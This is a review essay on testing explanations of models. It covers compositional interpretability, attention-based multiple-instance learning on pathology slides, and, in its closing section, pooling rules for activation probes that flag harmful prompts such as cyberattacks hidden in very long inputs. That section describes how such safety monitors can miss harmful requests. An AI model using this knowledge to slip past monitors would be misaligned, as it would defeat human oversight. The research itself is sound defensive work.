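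He illustrated this with a perfectly insulated building. Its rooms have thick walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If $T_i$ is the temperature of cubicle $i$ and $r_{ij}$ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles $i$ and $j$, then

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i).$$

The coefficient is large for two cubicles that share a partition, small for two that share a wall between rooms, and zero for two that don't touch. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and every cubicle borders the other one in its room and one in the other room. Suppose also that the coefficient is 1 per hour through a partition and 0.01 per hour through a wall. Temperature differences within a room then halve about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms' averages takes about 35 hours to halve. After a few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to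 predict the later temperatures of all four cubicles.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had shown mathematically that such a system can be represented as a set of independent groups plus a small aggregate system with one variable per group. Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this structure, but thought that it was common in nature. But he also suggested that it may seem common because systems without it largely escape our understanding.

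*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that the 1962 paper leaves out non-linearity. The heat equations are linear, so a small leak through a wall has a small effect. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference can grow until it changes the outcome, so a weak connection between groups can't be ignored for long.

Researchers can test the reply about interfaces by checking for near-decomposability, which means measuring whether influences within groups are much stronger than those between them. Lubana and colleagues found that a token's activation in a language model depends heavily on the tokens before it, so single tokens look like poor candidates for separate study. Attention pooling has only part of a near-decomposable structure. Other patches affect a patch's attention weight through a single total, the denominator, which is the kind of aggregate dependence Simon described. But their influence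 can be strong, because one patch with a very high raw score can push every other weight close to zero.

### Testing the combination step

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a criterion for inherent explainability that requires explaining how the parts of a model combine, as well as the parts themselves. The paper represents a model as a graph of operations and divides it into pieces. Each piece needs a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for that hypothesis, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the piece. Each step that joins pieces also needs a hypothesis and evidence. A model is inherently explainable if every piece and every join, up to the whole model, can be explained in this way.

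In their example, one piece of the model computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. Correct explanations of both pieces still leave open whether the model adds the two factors, multiplies them or includes an interaction. Suppose the baseline risk is 1%, older age alone raises it to 2%, and high blood pressure alone raises it to 3%. A patient with both has a risk of 4% if the increases add and 6% if the factors multiply, even though each factor alone has the same effect in both models.

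Merry and colleagues apply the criterion to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. They explain each predictor, combine the predictors into four clinical groups, and then combine the groups by adding on a logarithmic scale, which is the same as multiplying on the original scale. One interaction term is between age and blood pressure, so neither addition nor multiplication alone would have fully answered the question in their example.

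The criterion also shows why explaining every part can be easy and still useless. In a linear regression with 10,000 variables, each coefficient has a simple meaning and the contributions add together. Merry and colleagues consider such an explanation formally valid but uninformative for most audiences, unless the variables fall into meaningful groups. Wentworth's transistors have the same problem on a larger scale.

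Their case against dense neural networks is weaker. They calculate that a network with only 336 connections has about $10^{101}$ possible subgraphs, too many to search for meaningful ones. But a search doesn't have to examine every subgraph, so the number alone doesn't prove that finding a meaningful one is infeasible. They also say that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. PREDICT is a regression model, a type that people already regard as fairly transparent. The case study shows that the criterion can be met, but it doesn't test whether doctors or patients understand the result.

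*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) states a similar requirement mathematically. It builds on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024), which represents AI models as diagrams of boxes and wires. In the diagram of a decision tree or a linear model, the boxes already have meanings that people understand. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can be drawn the same way, but its internal boxes usually lack such meanings.

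Gauderis and colleagues require that the explanation of a component agree with what the component actually computes. Someone who has only the explanation should be able to rebuild the component closely. If component $k$ computes $f_k$ and the rebuilt version computes $\hat f_k$, the distance between them must satisfy

$$d(f_k, \hat f_k) \le \varepsilon .$$

If every component is rebuilt exactly, wiring them together reproduces the behaviour of the whole. Small errors, however, can grow along the way. Suppose $n$ components run in sequence, and each can enlarge an incoming error by a factor of at most $L$. The final error is then at most

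$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{n-1}).$$

For ten components and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is just under 0.02 if each component halves incoming errors, but about 10 if each doubles them. Good explanations of the components can therefore combine into a bad explanation of the system, so the combined explanation needs its own test.

Among explanations that are faithful enough, the framework also ranks the shortest highest. A full description of the transistors and weights is perfectly faithful but far too long, and a one-line summary may be wrong. Researchers may be able to shorten an explanation by dividing the model differently without changing what the model does. Gauderis and colleagues prove that a new division improves the explanation, by their measure, only if it shortens the description of the model by at least as much as any length it adds to the interpretation of the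 new components. They ran no experiments and leave practical tools to future work. As they acknowledge, their hope that compressed components will make sense to people rests on a conjecture.

### The case for system-level methods

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that systems of AI agents need new methods altogether. They accept that existing tools work well on individual components, such as the module that processes images. But they argue that using these tools means assuming people can understand a system by analysing its parts and combining the results, and that agentic systems fail in ways such an analysis can't capture.

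Part of their case concerns Shapley values, which require a score for every subset of components. They argue that in a pipeline of perception, planning, reasoning and tool use, most subsets are either undefined or certain to fail, so Shapley values can't assign credit meaningfully. This overstates the mathematical problem, because a subset that is certain to fail can score 0. If all four components are necessary, only one of the 16 subsets succeeds and each component gets a value of 1/4, just as each part got 1/2 in the AND example. The more serious problem arises when a run fails, because the full set then scores 0 as well. If no smaller set succeeds, every component gets 0, whichever one caused the failure.

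Zhu and colleagues also describe three obstacles to combining explanations of components. The explanations come in different forms, such as heat maps of pixels and logs of actions, with no common scale for comparing them. Errors take time to appear, so a mistake in perception might distort the reasoning two steps later and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. A system that serves many users at once can produce thousands of explanations, making it hard to tell which ones relate to a particular failure.

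These difficulties are plausible, but the paper supports them with hypothetical scenarios and citations and reports no experiment. It nevertheless concludes that its analysis "demonstrates" that component-level interpretability cannot illuminate emergent failures. Its arguments support the weaker claim that separate explanations of the components are incomplete, which the example of age and blood pressure is enough to establish.

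The stronger claim is that component explanations would still fail even with a correct account of how the components combine. Zhu and colleagues write that system behaviour can't be reduced to the "sum" of component explanations, but a sum is only one way of combining them. Their example of a delayed perception error can be explained naturally by what each step did and what it passed to the next. The new methods they call for, which would trace causes across many steps, would produce this kind of explanation. Weak emergence could support the stronger claim only for a failure that nobody could derive without running the whole system, and they don't identify one.

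The choice between studying components and whole systems may also be less stark than they suggest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* calls a similar contrast, between mechanistic and behavioural approaches to neural networks, misleading at best, because researchers need to observe behaviour to propose plausible mechanisms.

Zhu and colleagues suggest building benchmarks with deliberately engineered failures and judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose those failures. To test the stronger claim that analysing the parts is the wrong approach for such systems, researchers would need to give one group of investigators explanations of the components and a tested account of how they combine, and another group a system-level tool. If the second group diagnosed many more failures correctly, that would support the claim.

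## Multiple-instance learning: tests with labelled parts and with tissue slides

An explanation is easiest to test when researchers know in advance which parts determine the decision. In multiple-instance learning, they can build bags from items with known labels, train a model on the bag labels alone, and check whether its attributions identify the right items. Real tissue slides rarely allow this check because few have labelled patches.

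### The first attention heat maps

Before Ilse and colleagues proposed attention pooling, researchers either classified each instance and pooled the scores, or pooled the instance vectors and classified the result. The first design gave every instance a score, which the second did not, but its bag labels were often less accurate. Attention pooling also combines vectors, and Ilse and colleagues offered its weights as a "proxy" for the missing instance scores.

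Training does not ensure that positive instances get high weights. The bag label is the only training signal, so the weights can take any values that help the classifier predict the label correctly.

Ilse and colleagues' main demonstration used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it contained at least one 9, which is easy to confuse with a 4 or a 7. Bags held 10, 50 or 100 images on average, and the training sets had between 50 and 500 bags. With few training bags, attention pooling classified better than mean or maximum pooling. In an example bag of 13 images, the model gave high weights to all the 9s. They showed several such examples but did not measure how often the weights were right.

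They also tested 100 images of colon tissue with 22,444 labelled cell nuclei. An image was positive if it contained at least one nucleus of the epithelial type, from which colon cancer develops. Attention pooling reached an accuracy of 0.904, compared with 0.842 for a model that classified each patch and took the maximum. A heat map of the weights matched the labelled epithelial patches well, but the researchers again compared them by eye.

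To draw the map, they rescaled the weights:

$$a'_k = \frac{a_k - \min(\mathbf{a})}{\max(\mathbf{a}) - \min(\mathbf{a})} .$$

Rescaling sets the lowest weight to 0 and the highest to 1, however close together they were. Suppose a slide has 100 patches with weights between 0.0099 and 0.0101. The model does little more than average them, but its heat map still runs from fully dark to fully bright, as it would if one patch held 90% of the weight.

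### Accurate models with misleading weights

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, measured how well attention weights detect important instances, which Ilse and colleagues had judged by eye. They calculated the weights' AUROC within positive bags. Each bag had 250 instances, which were random points in four dimensions, handwritten digits, or protein measurements from single breast cancer cells. Under the simplest rule, a bag was positive if it contained one particular kind of instance. The other rules required two kinds together (AND) or exactly one of the two (exclusive-or). Haab and colleagues counted instances of either kind as important.

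For each combination of data and rule, they picked the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy, as a user without instance labels would have to do. They trained each configuration 100 times from different random starting points, and called it bad if at least 10% of its runs had an AUROC below 0.65. The table gives the mean AUROC of the weights, with the number of bad configurations in brackets.

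| Data | One kind | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.75 (1 of 5) | 0.59 (5 of 5) | 0.72 (5 of 5) |
| Digits | 0.80 (0 of 5) | 0.69 (2 of 5) | 0.84 (2 of 5) |
| Cells | 0.76 (1 of 5) | 0.75 (3 of 5) | 0.77 (3 of 5) |

On average the weights were informative, but 22 of the 45 configurations were bad. Accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of the weights. On random points with the simplest rule, every selected model had a validation accuracy of 100%, but the quality of the weights varied widely. On the exclusive-or task with digits, Haab and colleagues found that the AUROC of the weights differed by as much as 0.83 among the most accurate tenth of one configuration's runs.

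In the bad models, the weights were nearly uniform over most of the data, except for a small minority of instances that were not always positive. This may be because, under the simplest rule, about half the instances in a positive bag were positive, so a plain average of the vectors was enough to recognise the bag and more selective weights would have helped little. If so, the nearly uniform weights correctly describe the pooling step, but they don't show which instances matter.

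Haab and colleagues suggest combining the weights of 20 models. When the models came from several configurations, the share of bad results fell to zero on seven of the nine tasks. On random points with the AND rule, it fell from 69% to 15%. Combined weights are a better guide to the data, but they don't explain any one model's decision. They would explain a diagnosis only if all 20 models had made it together.

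A model can also be accurate for a reason that the labelling rule excludes. If one positive part makes a bag positive, adding another part can never make it negative. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, used this property to design "algorithmic unit tests". They built artificial training sets with a shortcut that a model obeying the rule could not exploit, and test sets on which the shortcut gives wrong answers. None of the five prominent deep models they tested respected the rule. The models could learn to call a bag positive unless it contained a telltale negative instance. In such a model that instance determines the label, so a high weight on it would be accurate, but a reader who takes highly weighted patches for signs of cancer would draw the opposite conclusion.

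### Evidence for and against a class

As Javed and colleagues pointed out, evidence against cancer can also get a high attention weight. Whether a patch raises or lowers the cancer score depends on the classifier that follows. Suppose three patches are described by the numbers 2, −4 and 0, their weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the classifier uses the weighted sum as its score for cancer. The score is 0.6 − 2.4 + 0 = −1.8. The second patch has the highest weight, and it lowers the score by 2.4.

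Early and colleagues therefore separate two questions: which instances matter, and which classes each one supports. They extended the digit bags to four classes. A bag with an 8 but no 9 belongs to class 1, a bag with a 9 but no 8 to class 2, a bag with both to class 3, and a bag with neither to class 0. An 8 supports classes 1 and 3 and counts against classes 0 and 2. The model can recognise class 3 only if both digits leave clear traces in the pooled vector, so both tend to get high weights. A 9 counts against class 1, but its weight can't show this because it is the same for every class.

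Their method, MILLI, gives each instance a signed score for each class. It first runs the model on each instance alone and ranks the instances by the model's output. It then draws many random subsets of the bag, using the ranking to set how likely each instance is to be included, and runs the model on each subset. Finally, it fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output for a class from which instances are present. An instance's coefficient is its score for that class.

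Early and colleagues compared the rankings from several methods with the correct ones, using a measure that equals 1 for a perfect ranking; mistakes near the top lower it most. They used the digits, photographs cut into about 30 segments for an object-recognition task, and the same colon tissue as Ilse and colleagues. The table gives the results for their attention-based model.

| Method | Photographs | Four-class digits | Colon tissue |
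|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Each instance alone | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Average of the previous two | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| MILLI | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

Attention came last on all three tasks. This was partly inevitable, because the scoring requires a separate ranking for each class and attention produces only one. MILLI did much better than the other methods on the digits, where the label depends on a combination, but on colon tissue it did worse than testing each patch alone. Leave-one-out also did badly on colon tissue, probably because about 27% of the instances in those bags are key ones, so when one is deleted, the other key instances still support the label. The best method depends on how the parts interact, which is usually unknown for a new diagnostic task.

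Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, train the model itself to separate supporting from opposing evidence. They add a second attention network that shares the patch encoder and the classifier with the first. The training loss has three terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} .$$

The first is small when the main network gives the right label, the second when the other network gives that label a much lower score, and the third when the two networks' raw attention scores stay close. The other network therefore learns a small change in the attention weights that would undermine the decision, and the parts it gives more weight should be the opposing evidence.

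They tested this on the four-class digits and on a task with adjacent pairs, in which a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In the second task, a 2 is evidence for a positive label only if a 1 or a 3 is also present. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every relevant part ranks above every other part. The table gives this area for supporting evidence alone, and then the average for supporting and opposing evidence.

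| Attribution | Digits: supporting | Digits: both | Pairs: supporting | Pairs: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Attention, standard model | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Each instance alone, standard model | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Trained counterfactual attention | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

Ordinary attention found the supporting digits about as well as any other method, but it failed on the opposing digits. To score opposition, Chraki and colleagues had to reverse the weights, treating the lowest weight as the strongest opposition. But a low weight may only mean that an image is irrelevant, and an opposing image can have a high weight.

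Chraki and colleagues write that their method has the highest scores on both tasks. That is wrong for supporting digits, where testing each instance alone scored 87.9 against their method's 86.8, though the gap is within the variation between runs. Their method has a clearer lead on adjacent pairs, but the two scores there are for different models. The counterfactual model also classified the bags better (AUROC 0.941 against 0.857), so part of its lead may come from having learned the task better. For someone who has to explain an existing model, running each instance alone takes little computation and did surprisingly well.

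### Slides with outlined tumours

A few slide collections come close to having known answers. In Camelyon16, the breast cancer set, experts marked the tumours, so researchers can check whether attention falls inside them. Chraki and colleagues did this for several models. The standard attention model scored 93.2 on the same precision-recall measure, and their own model scored 94.8. TransMIL, the transformer that mixes information between patches, classified the slides almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but its attention scored only 28.2. The mixing may explain the low score, because each weight then no longer refers to one patch alone.

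Another approach traces the decision back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, give the basic rule. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer has weight $w_{jk}$, its relevance is

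$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k .$$

Each neuron gets a share in proportion to what it contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Shares can be negative. In the example with three patches, the shares are 0.6, −2.4 and 0, so the patch with the highest attention weight correctly appears as evidence against cancer.

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) applied relevance propagation to slide models in *xMIL*. They tested it on three artificial tasks and four pathology datasets, and found it more faithful to the models' predictions than earlier methods. The improvement was greatest for biomarkers, which are molecular traits of a tumour such as a mutation. Nobody can outline a mutation on a slide, so faithfulness on these tasks can't be measured by agreement with an expert's drawing.

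### Removing patches

The usual substitute for patch labels is a removal test:

1. Run the model on the full slide and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the patches by the attribution under test.
3. Delete the highest-ranked patches, for example the top 5%, and run the model again. An attention model recalculates its weights over the patches that remain.
4. Repeat with more and more patches, and plot the probability against the share deleted.
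5. Do the same with patches in random order.

If the ranking is good, the probability should fall faster than with random deletions. Early and colleagues measured this difference on the four-class digits, again averaging over classes. For the attention-based model, the difference was 0.181 with MILLI's ranking and 0.002 with the attention weights, so the attention weights were hardly better than chance.

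Li and Su also ran the opposite test, keeping only the chosen patches. The table shows the average changes in score for attention and for other ways of choosing patches.

| Patches chosen by | Only these remain | These removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Gradient saliency ranks patches by how sensitive the output is to small changes in them. GCE-MIL is Li and Su's own method, which trains a selector together with the classifier. The selector gives each patch $i$ a gate $\pi_i$ between 0 and 1, and a penalty keeps the average gate near or below 5%. The selected patches should also cover eight written descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation". If $r_{im}$ measures how well patch $i$ matches description $m$, the coverage of that description is

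$$v_m = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \pi_i r_{im}) .$$

If two fully selected patches each match a description at 0.8, their combined coverage of it is 0.96, so a third similar patch would add little. After training, the method keeps the patches with gates above 0.5 and adds others until coverage reaches 0.95.

The selected patches passed both tests, but they explain a different model from the one Li and Su started with. On BRACS, the set of breast tissue slides, adding GCE-MIL raised the macro-F1 of the standard attention model from 0.634 to 0.703. In their breakdown of the method on the same slides, removing the chosen patches lowered the score by 0.090 with an unrestricted selector and by 0.318 with a limit on the number of patches. The training seems to have made a few patches necessary rather than finding the patches that the original model needed. This may still be a good way to build a model that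 people can check.

Scores averaged over many slides also don't show the result for each slide. Li and Su define sufficiency by the output for a single slide, but two sets of predictions can have the same macro-F1 and still disagree about many slides.

A faithful ranking doesn't always produce a steady fall in confidence as patches are removed. Suppose a model takes the maximum over patches, and a slide has 100 equally clear tumour patches. With a perfect ranking, the output stays the same until the hundredth tumour patch is removed and then drops all at once. Chraki and colleagues expect a steady fall, and they criticise the standard attention model because its curve sometimes rises. A rise does show that the model isn't ranking patches by how much they support its decision, because it became more confident without patches that supposedly supported it.

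### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

A slide with patches removed may look unlike anything in the training data. If the model's confidence then drops, the cause could be the unfamiliar input rather than the lost evidence. Early and colleagues argue that multiple-instance models largely avoid this problem because they accept bags of any size, so patches can be removed without replacing them. A network for single images needs an input of fixed size, so any deleted region has to be filled in.

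That shows whether the model can process the smaller bag, but its output may not mean the same thing as before. If the model was trained on slides with thousands of patches, a slide with eight is unlike anything in its training data. Removing every tumour patch can also leave inflamed tissue that normally occurs only next to a tumour.

Deleting random patches partly checks whether models are disturbed just by having fewer patches. In Li and Su's experiment, these deletions changed the score by only 0.001, so the smaller number of patches did not by itself disturb the models. The check is weaker for the opposite test, which removes almost the whole slide. Keeping only random patches lowered the score by 0.180, but this drop combines the effects of losing evidence and of having an unusually small bag.

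Another remedy is to retrain. Sadafi and colleagues did this to study which pixels in microscope images of blood cells mattered for diagnosing types of leukaemia. They deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest, trained a new model on the damaged images and measured its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with these gaps, a fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels held useful information. However, the result no longer concerns the original model. If accuracy stays the same, the new model may have learned to use evidence that the original did not use.

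Sadafi and colleagues compared relevance propagation with three other methods in this way, with retraining, and also by deleting and inserting pixels without retraining. GradCAM, a gradient-based method, did best on a dataset of 106 patients. On a larger dataset of 242 blood smears, relevance propagation shared the lead in both tests, but with a different method in each. A claim that one attribution method is more faithful than another may therefore hold only for the dataset and test used.

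### Editing the tissue

Researchers can also avoid gaps by replacing tissue with other plausible tissue. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) change parts of a slide until the classifier changes its answer. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on 141 million patches from 10,484 slides. To turn a normal slide into a tumour slide, they find the feature most strongly associated with tumours and shift the vectors of selected patches towards a typical example of it. An image generator then draws tissue to match the new vectors and blends each edit into its surroundings. They run the edited patches back through the encoder and the same classifier, starting with those that had the highest attention weights.

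Qin and colleagues tested nine kinds of change on 134 slides. The share of patches they had to edit varied enormously:

| Change | Patches edited | Probability of the new class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, growth pattern 4 to 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | about 6% | near 1.0 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | about 25% | near 1.0 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to negative | 50% | near 1.0 |
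| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

HPV is a virus that causes some of these cancers. The last two rows show that a classifier's output can be much easier to change in one direction than in the other. A heat map of the original slide would not show this.

When Qin and colleagues edited patches of normal slides to look more like tumour, the classifier's average probability of a tumour rose from 0.02 to 0.72 after about 50 edited patches and to 0.99 after about 140. The classifier seems to accumulate evidence from many patches, whereas a pathologist would diagnose cancer from a single patch of clear tumour. However, each edited patch may have been less convincing than real tumour. Inserting patches of real tumour would distinguish between these explanations.

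For all nine changes in this experiment, editing the patches with the highest attention weights shifted the prediction at least as much as editing randomly chosen ones. So the weights did help to locate tissue the classifier was sensitive to, even if they are a flawed record of the evidence for its decision.

The method answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs only if its edits look like real tissue. Two of six pathologists reviewed each of 30 cases without knowing which method made each image. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image more plausible than both alternatives' images, and in 58 they found the edited image closer to the intended class than the original. The alternatives were simplified versions of the same approach, and one left visible seams, so these ratings don't show that pathologists would take SCALE's images for real tissue.

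The method shows what would have changed a decision, which may differ from what produced it. Turning 6% of a healthy colon slide into tumour shows that the classifier responds to tumour, but not which patches led it to classify the original slide as normal. For a healthy slide, the best answer may be all of them.

### Decisions made from concepts

Features can also serve as the input to the decision. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each patch vector of 512 numbers as 2,048 features, of which about 10 are active in a typical patch. Only 74 features were ever active across 7.7 million patches, few enough for a pathologist to inspect by looking at the patches in which each is strongest.

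The model weights the patches by attention, adds up their features and applies a linear classifier. If $h_{pi}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in patch $p$, $a_p$ the attention weight of the patch and $w_{ci}$ the classifier's weight for feature $i$ and class $c$, the contribution of the feature to the class is

$$\kappa_{ci} = w_{ci} \sum_p a_p h_{pi} .$$

The contributions add up to the model's score for the class, apart from a constant. The attention network also takes only the features as input, so someone with the feature activations and the trained weights could reproduce the decision exactly. Few explanations of slides allow this. Accuracy was slightly lower than with standard attention on Camelyon16 (0.907 compared with 0.922) and slightly higher on a set of prostate slides (0.916 compared with 0.892).

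The weak point is that some features have no clear meaning. The pathologist judged that 75% of the features found in the breast cancer set and 86% of those in the prostate set captured a single tissue pattern. The others mix patterns, so even an exact sum can contain terms that nobody can interpret.

On the prostate slides, three of the ten features that contributed most reflected blur or tissue edges, which have no diagnostic content. Sun and colleagues set the features for artefacts and other irrelevant content to zero and retrained the model. Accuracy stayed at 0.916 on the prostate slides and rose to 0.926 on the breast cancer slides. A heat map might have highlighted the tissue edges, but it could not have shown that the model was using blur or given anyone a way to stop the model from using it.

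*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* uses written concepts instead of learned features. A model trained on pairs of images and captions scores how well each concept fits a patch, and a linear classifier combines the scores from the patches with the highest attention. Of the top 20 patches, 87.1% lay inside the tumour on Camelyon16 and 85.3% on the prostate slides. In a preliminary experiment, however, the captioned-image model gave high scores for "fibrous tissue" to patches full of fat cells. After noticing this, the researchers had a pathologist check five high-scoring patches for every concept so that they could remove the concepts that did not fit. Without this check, the explanations could have been false even though the classifier's arithmetic was transparent.

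### When one patch is too large

Most of these slide methods treat the patch as the smallest part. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *One Tile, Multiple Instances*, argue that a patch can be too coarse. They study smears and fluid samples, in which a patch 1,200 pixels wide may contain a few abnormal cells among many normal ones. The encoder turns everything in the patch into one vector, and attention can give that vector only one weight.

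Liu and colleagues use the vectors that the encoder already computes for small regions inside each patch. They sort these vectors into four groups by similarity, average each group, and pass the four averages on as separate instances. This avoids cutting smaller patches, which would give the encoder less context and require many more patches. Across four datasets, three encoders, two attention models and three measures, the method improved 67 of 72 results. The three measures are computed from the same predictions, so the results amount to far fewer than 72 independent confirmations.

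Their control experiments are more informative. On respiratory samples, the AUROC was 0.812 with one standard vector per patch and 0.889 with four groups. Averaging all the small regions into a single vector gave 0.841, so more than a third of the gain came from replacing the standard vector rather than from splitting the patch. Assigning regions to four groups at random gave only 0.833, which suggests that grouping similar regions also matters. Patches a quarter as wide gave 0.855.

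Liu and colleagues measured classification and did not test whether the finer weights explain decisions better. They also studied only samples of loose cells, and the results may differ for solid tissue. Still, the result raises a problem for removal tests. Deleting a patch removes its abnormal cells and everything around them, so even a large effect doesn't show which of the patch's contents mattered. The groups don't fully solve this, because regions of a patch can exchange information in the encoder before Liu and colleagues separate them.

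### Labelled bags and real slides

Researchers can test whether an attribution correctly identifies evidence against a class, or parts that count only in combination, only on bags whose parts have known labels. Expert outlines on slides mark where the tumour is, but they don't show whether a benign patch lowered the score or had no effect. Small artificial tasks also make it practical to repeat training many times. Haab and colleagues trained each configuration 100 times and found that equally accurate models can have very different weights.

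However, the labels describe the rule that produced the bag, and the model may have learned a different one, as Raff and Holt found. An attribution that faithfully describes such a model will score poorly. A poor score on labelled bags could therefore mean that the attribution is wrong or that the model learned a different rule, and distinguishing the two requires removing or changing parts and checking how the model responds.

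Tests on tissue slides revealed problems that the digit bags did not contain, such as several separate groups of patches that each support the same diagnosis, features that respond to blur, and abnormal cells lost inside a larger patch. They also test methods on thousands of parts, where fitting a regression to random subsets takes a lot of computation.

A combined design would put parts with known labels into real slides. Qin and colleagues mention work by Kaczmarzyk and colleagues that adds, removes or copies patch vectors in a slide. If researchers added confirmed tumour patches to a healthy slide one at a time, they would know which parts had changed the diagnosis. They could then check whether an attribution identified those patches among thousands of ordinary ones.

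## Comparing ways to pool token scores over long text

A long prompt to a language model can contain nearly a million tokens, many times the number of patches in a tissue slide. Pooling rules that work well on short prompts can miss almost every harmful request in long ones.

### From token scores to one label

A linear probe multiplies the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ by a learned vector $w$ and adds a constant:

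$$z_t = w^\top x_t + b .$$

The pooling rule combines the scores $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ into one number, and the text gets a positive label if that number is above a threshold. As in multiple-instance learning, the training labels usually apply to whole texts.

Two invented texts of 100 tokens show how much the pooling rule matters. In text A, one token in the middle scores 10 and the others score 0. In text B, ten neighbouring tokens in the middle score 4 and the others score 0. The moving average in the table starts at $m_0 = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the rolling window has $r = 10$ tokens.

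| Rule | Pooled score | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Last token | $z_n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 10 | 4 |
| Moving average, then maximum | $\max_t m_t$, where $m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$ | 5 | 4.0 |
| Rolling window | $\max_t \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=t-r+1}^{t} z_j$ | 1 | 4 |
| Softmax | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t$ proportional to $\exp(z_t)$ | 10.0 | 3.4 |

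Suppose the high score in text A comes from the name of a virus in a harmless question, while text B contains a real request for help with an attack. The mean and the rolling window correctly rank B above A, but the maximum, the moving average and softmax pooling rank A higher. The moving average barely reduces the high score because it puts 94% of its weight on the latest four tokens.

Attention pooling also computes $\sum_t a_t z_t$, but as in the slide models, the weights $a_t$ come from a second learned score $u_t$.

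Rolling attention computes this weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result:

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-r+1}^{t} \exp(u_j)\, z_j}{\sum_{j=t-r+1}^{t} \exp(u_j)} .$$

### Results on ordinary prompts

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling rules, including two that were new to activation probes, softmax pooling and the rolling window. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with similar results, while last-token pooling consistently performed poorly. The maximum and the rolling window came close to the best three only on a set of medical dialogues.

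McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on the whole conversation, but that specific words may reveal them in the medical dialogues. Their training data may also have contributed to the result, because they had removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. This made relying on single tokens less useful to a probe.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) also got good results with learned weights in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, where they pooled activation vectors across tokens and layers before classifying them. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, the F1 score (a measure out of 100 that combines misses and false alarms) was 73.5 with fixed mean or maximum pooling, 80.5 with learned attention weights, and 84.5 with a larger attention network. The larger network added 35 million parameters and fixed pooling only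 about 3,000, so part of the gain may come from size. Their maximum pooling takes the highest value of each activation number separately, so the pooled vector may not match any token in the text, which makes it hard to trace back to particular tokens.

### Prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling rules on far longer inputs. They trained probes to detect cyberattacks from activations in a middle layer of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation prompts, which were also short.

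The validation prompts also set the threshold. If $E_i(\tau)$ is the error rate of type $i$ at threshold $\tau$, the chosen threshold minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\, E_i(\tau)}{\sum_i c_i},$$

where the weight $c_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks.

For the long test, Kramár and colleagues took coding requests from real users and added related code repositories before or after each one. This gave 812 harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Both sets contain huge amounts of code, so a probe can't tell them apart by length alone.

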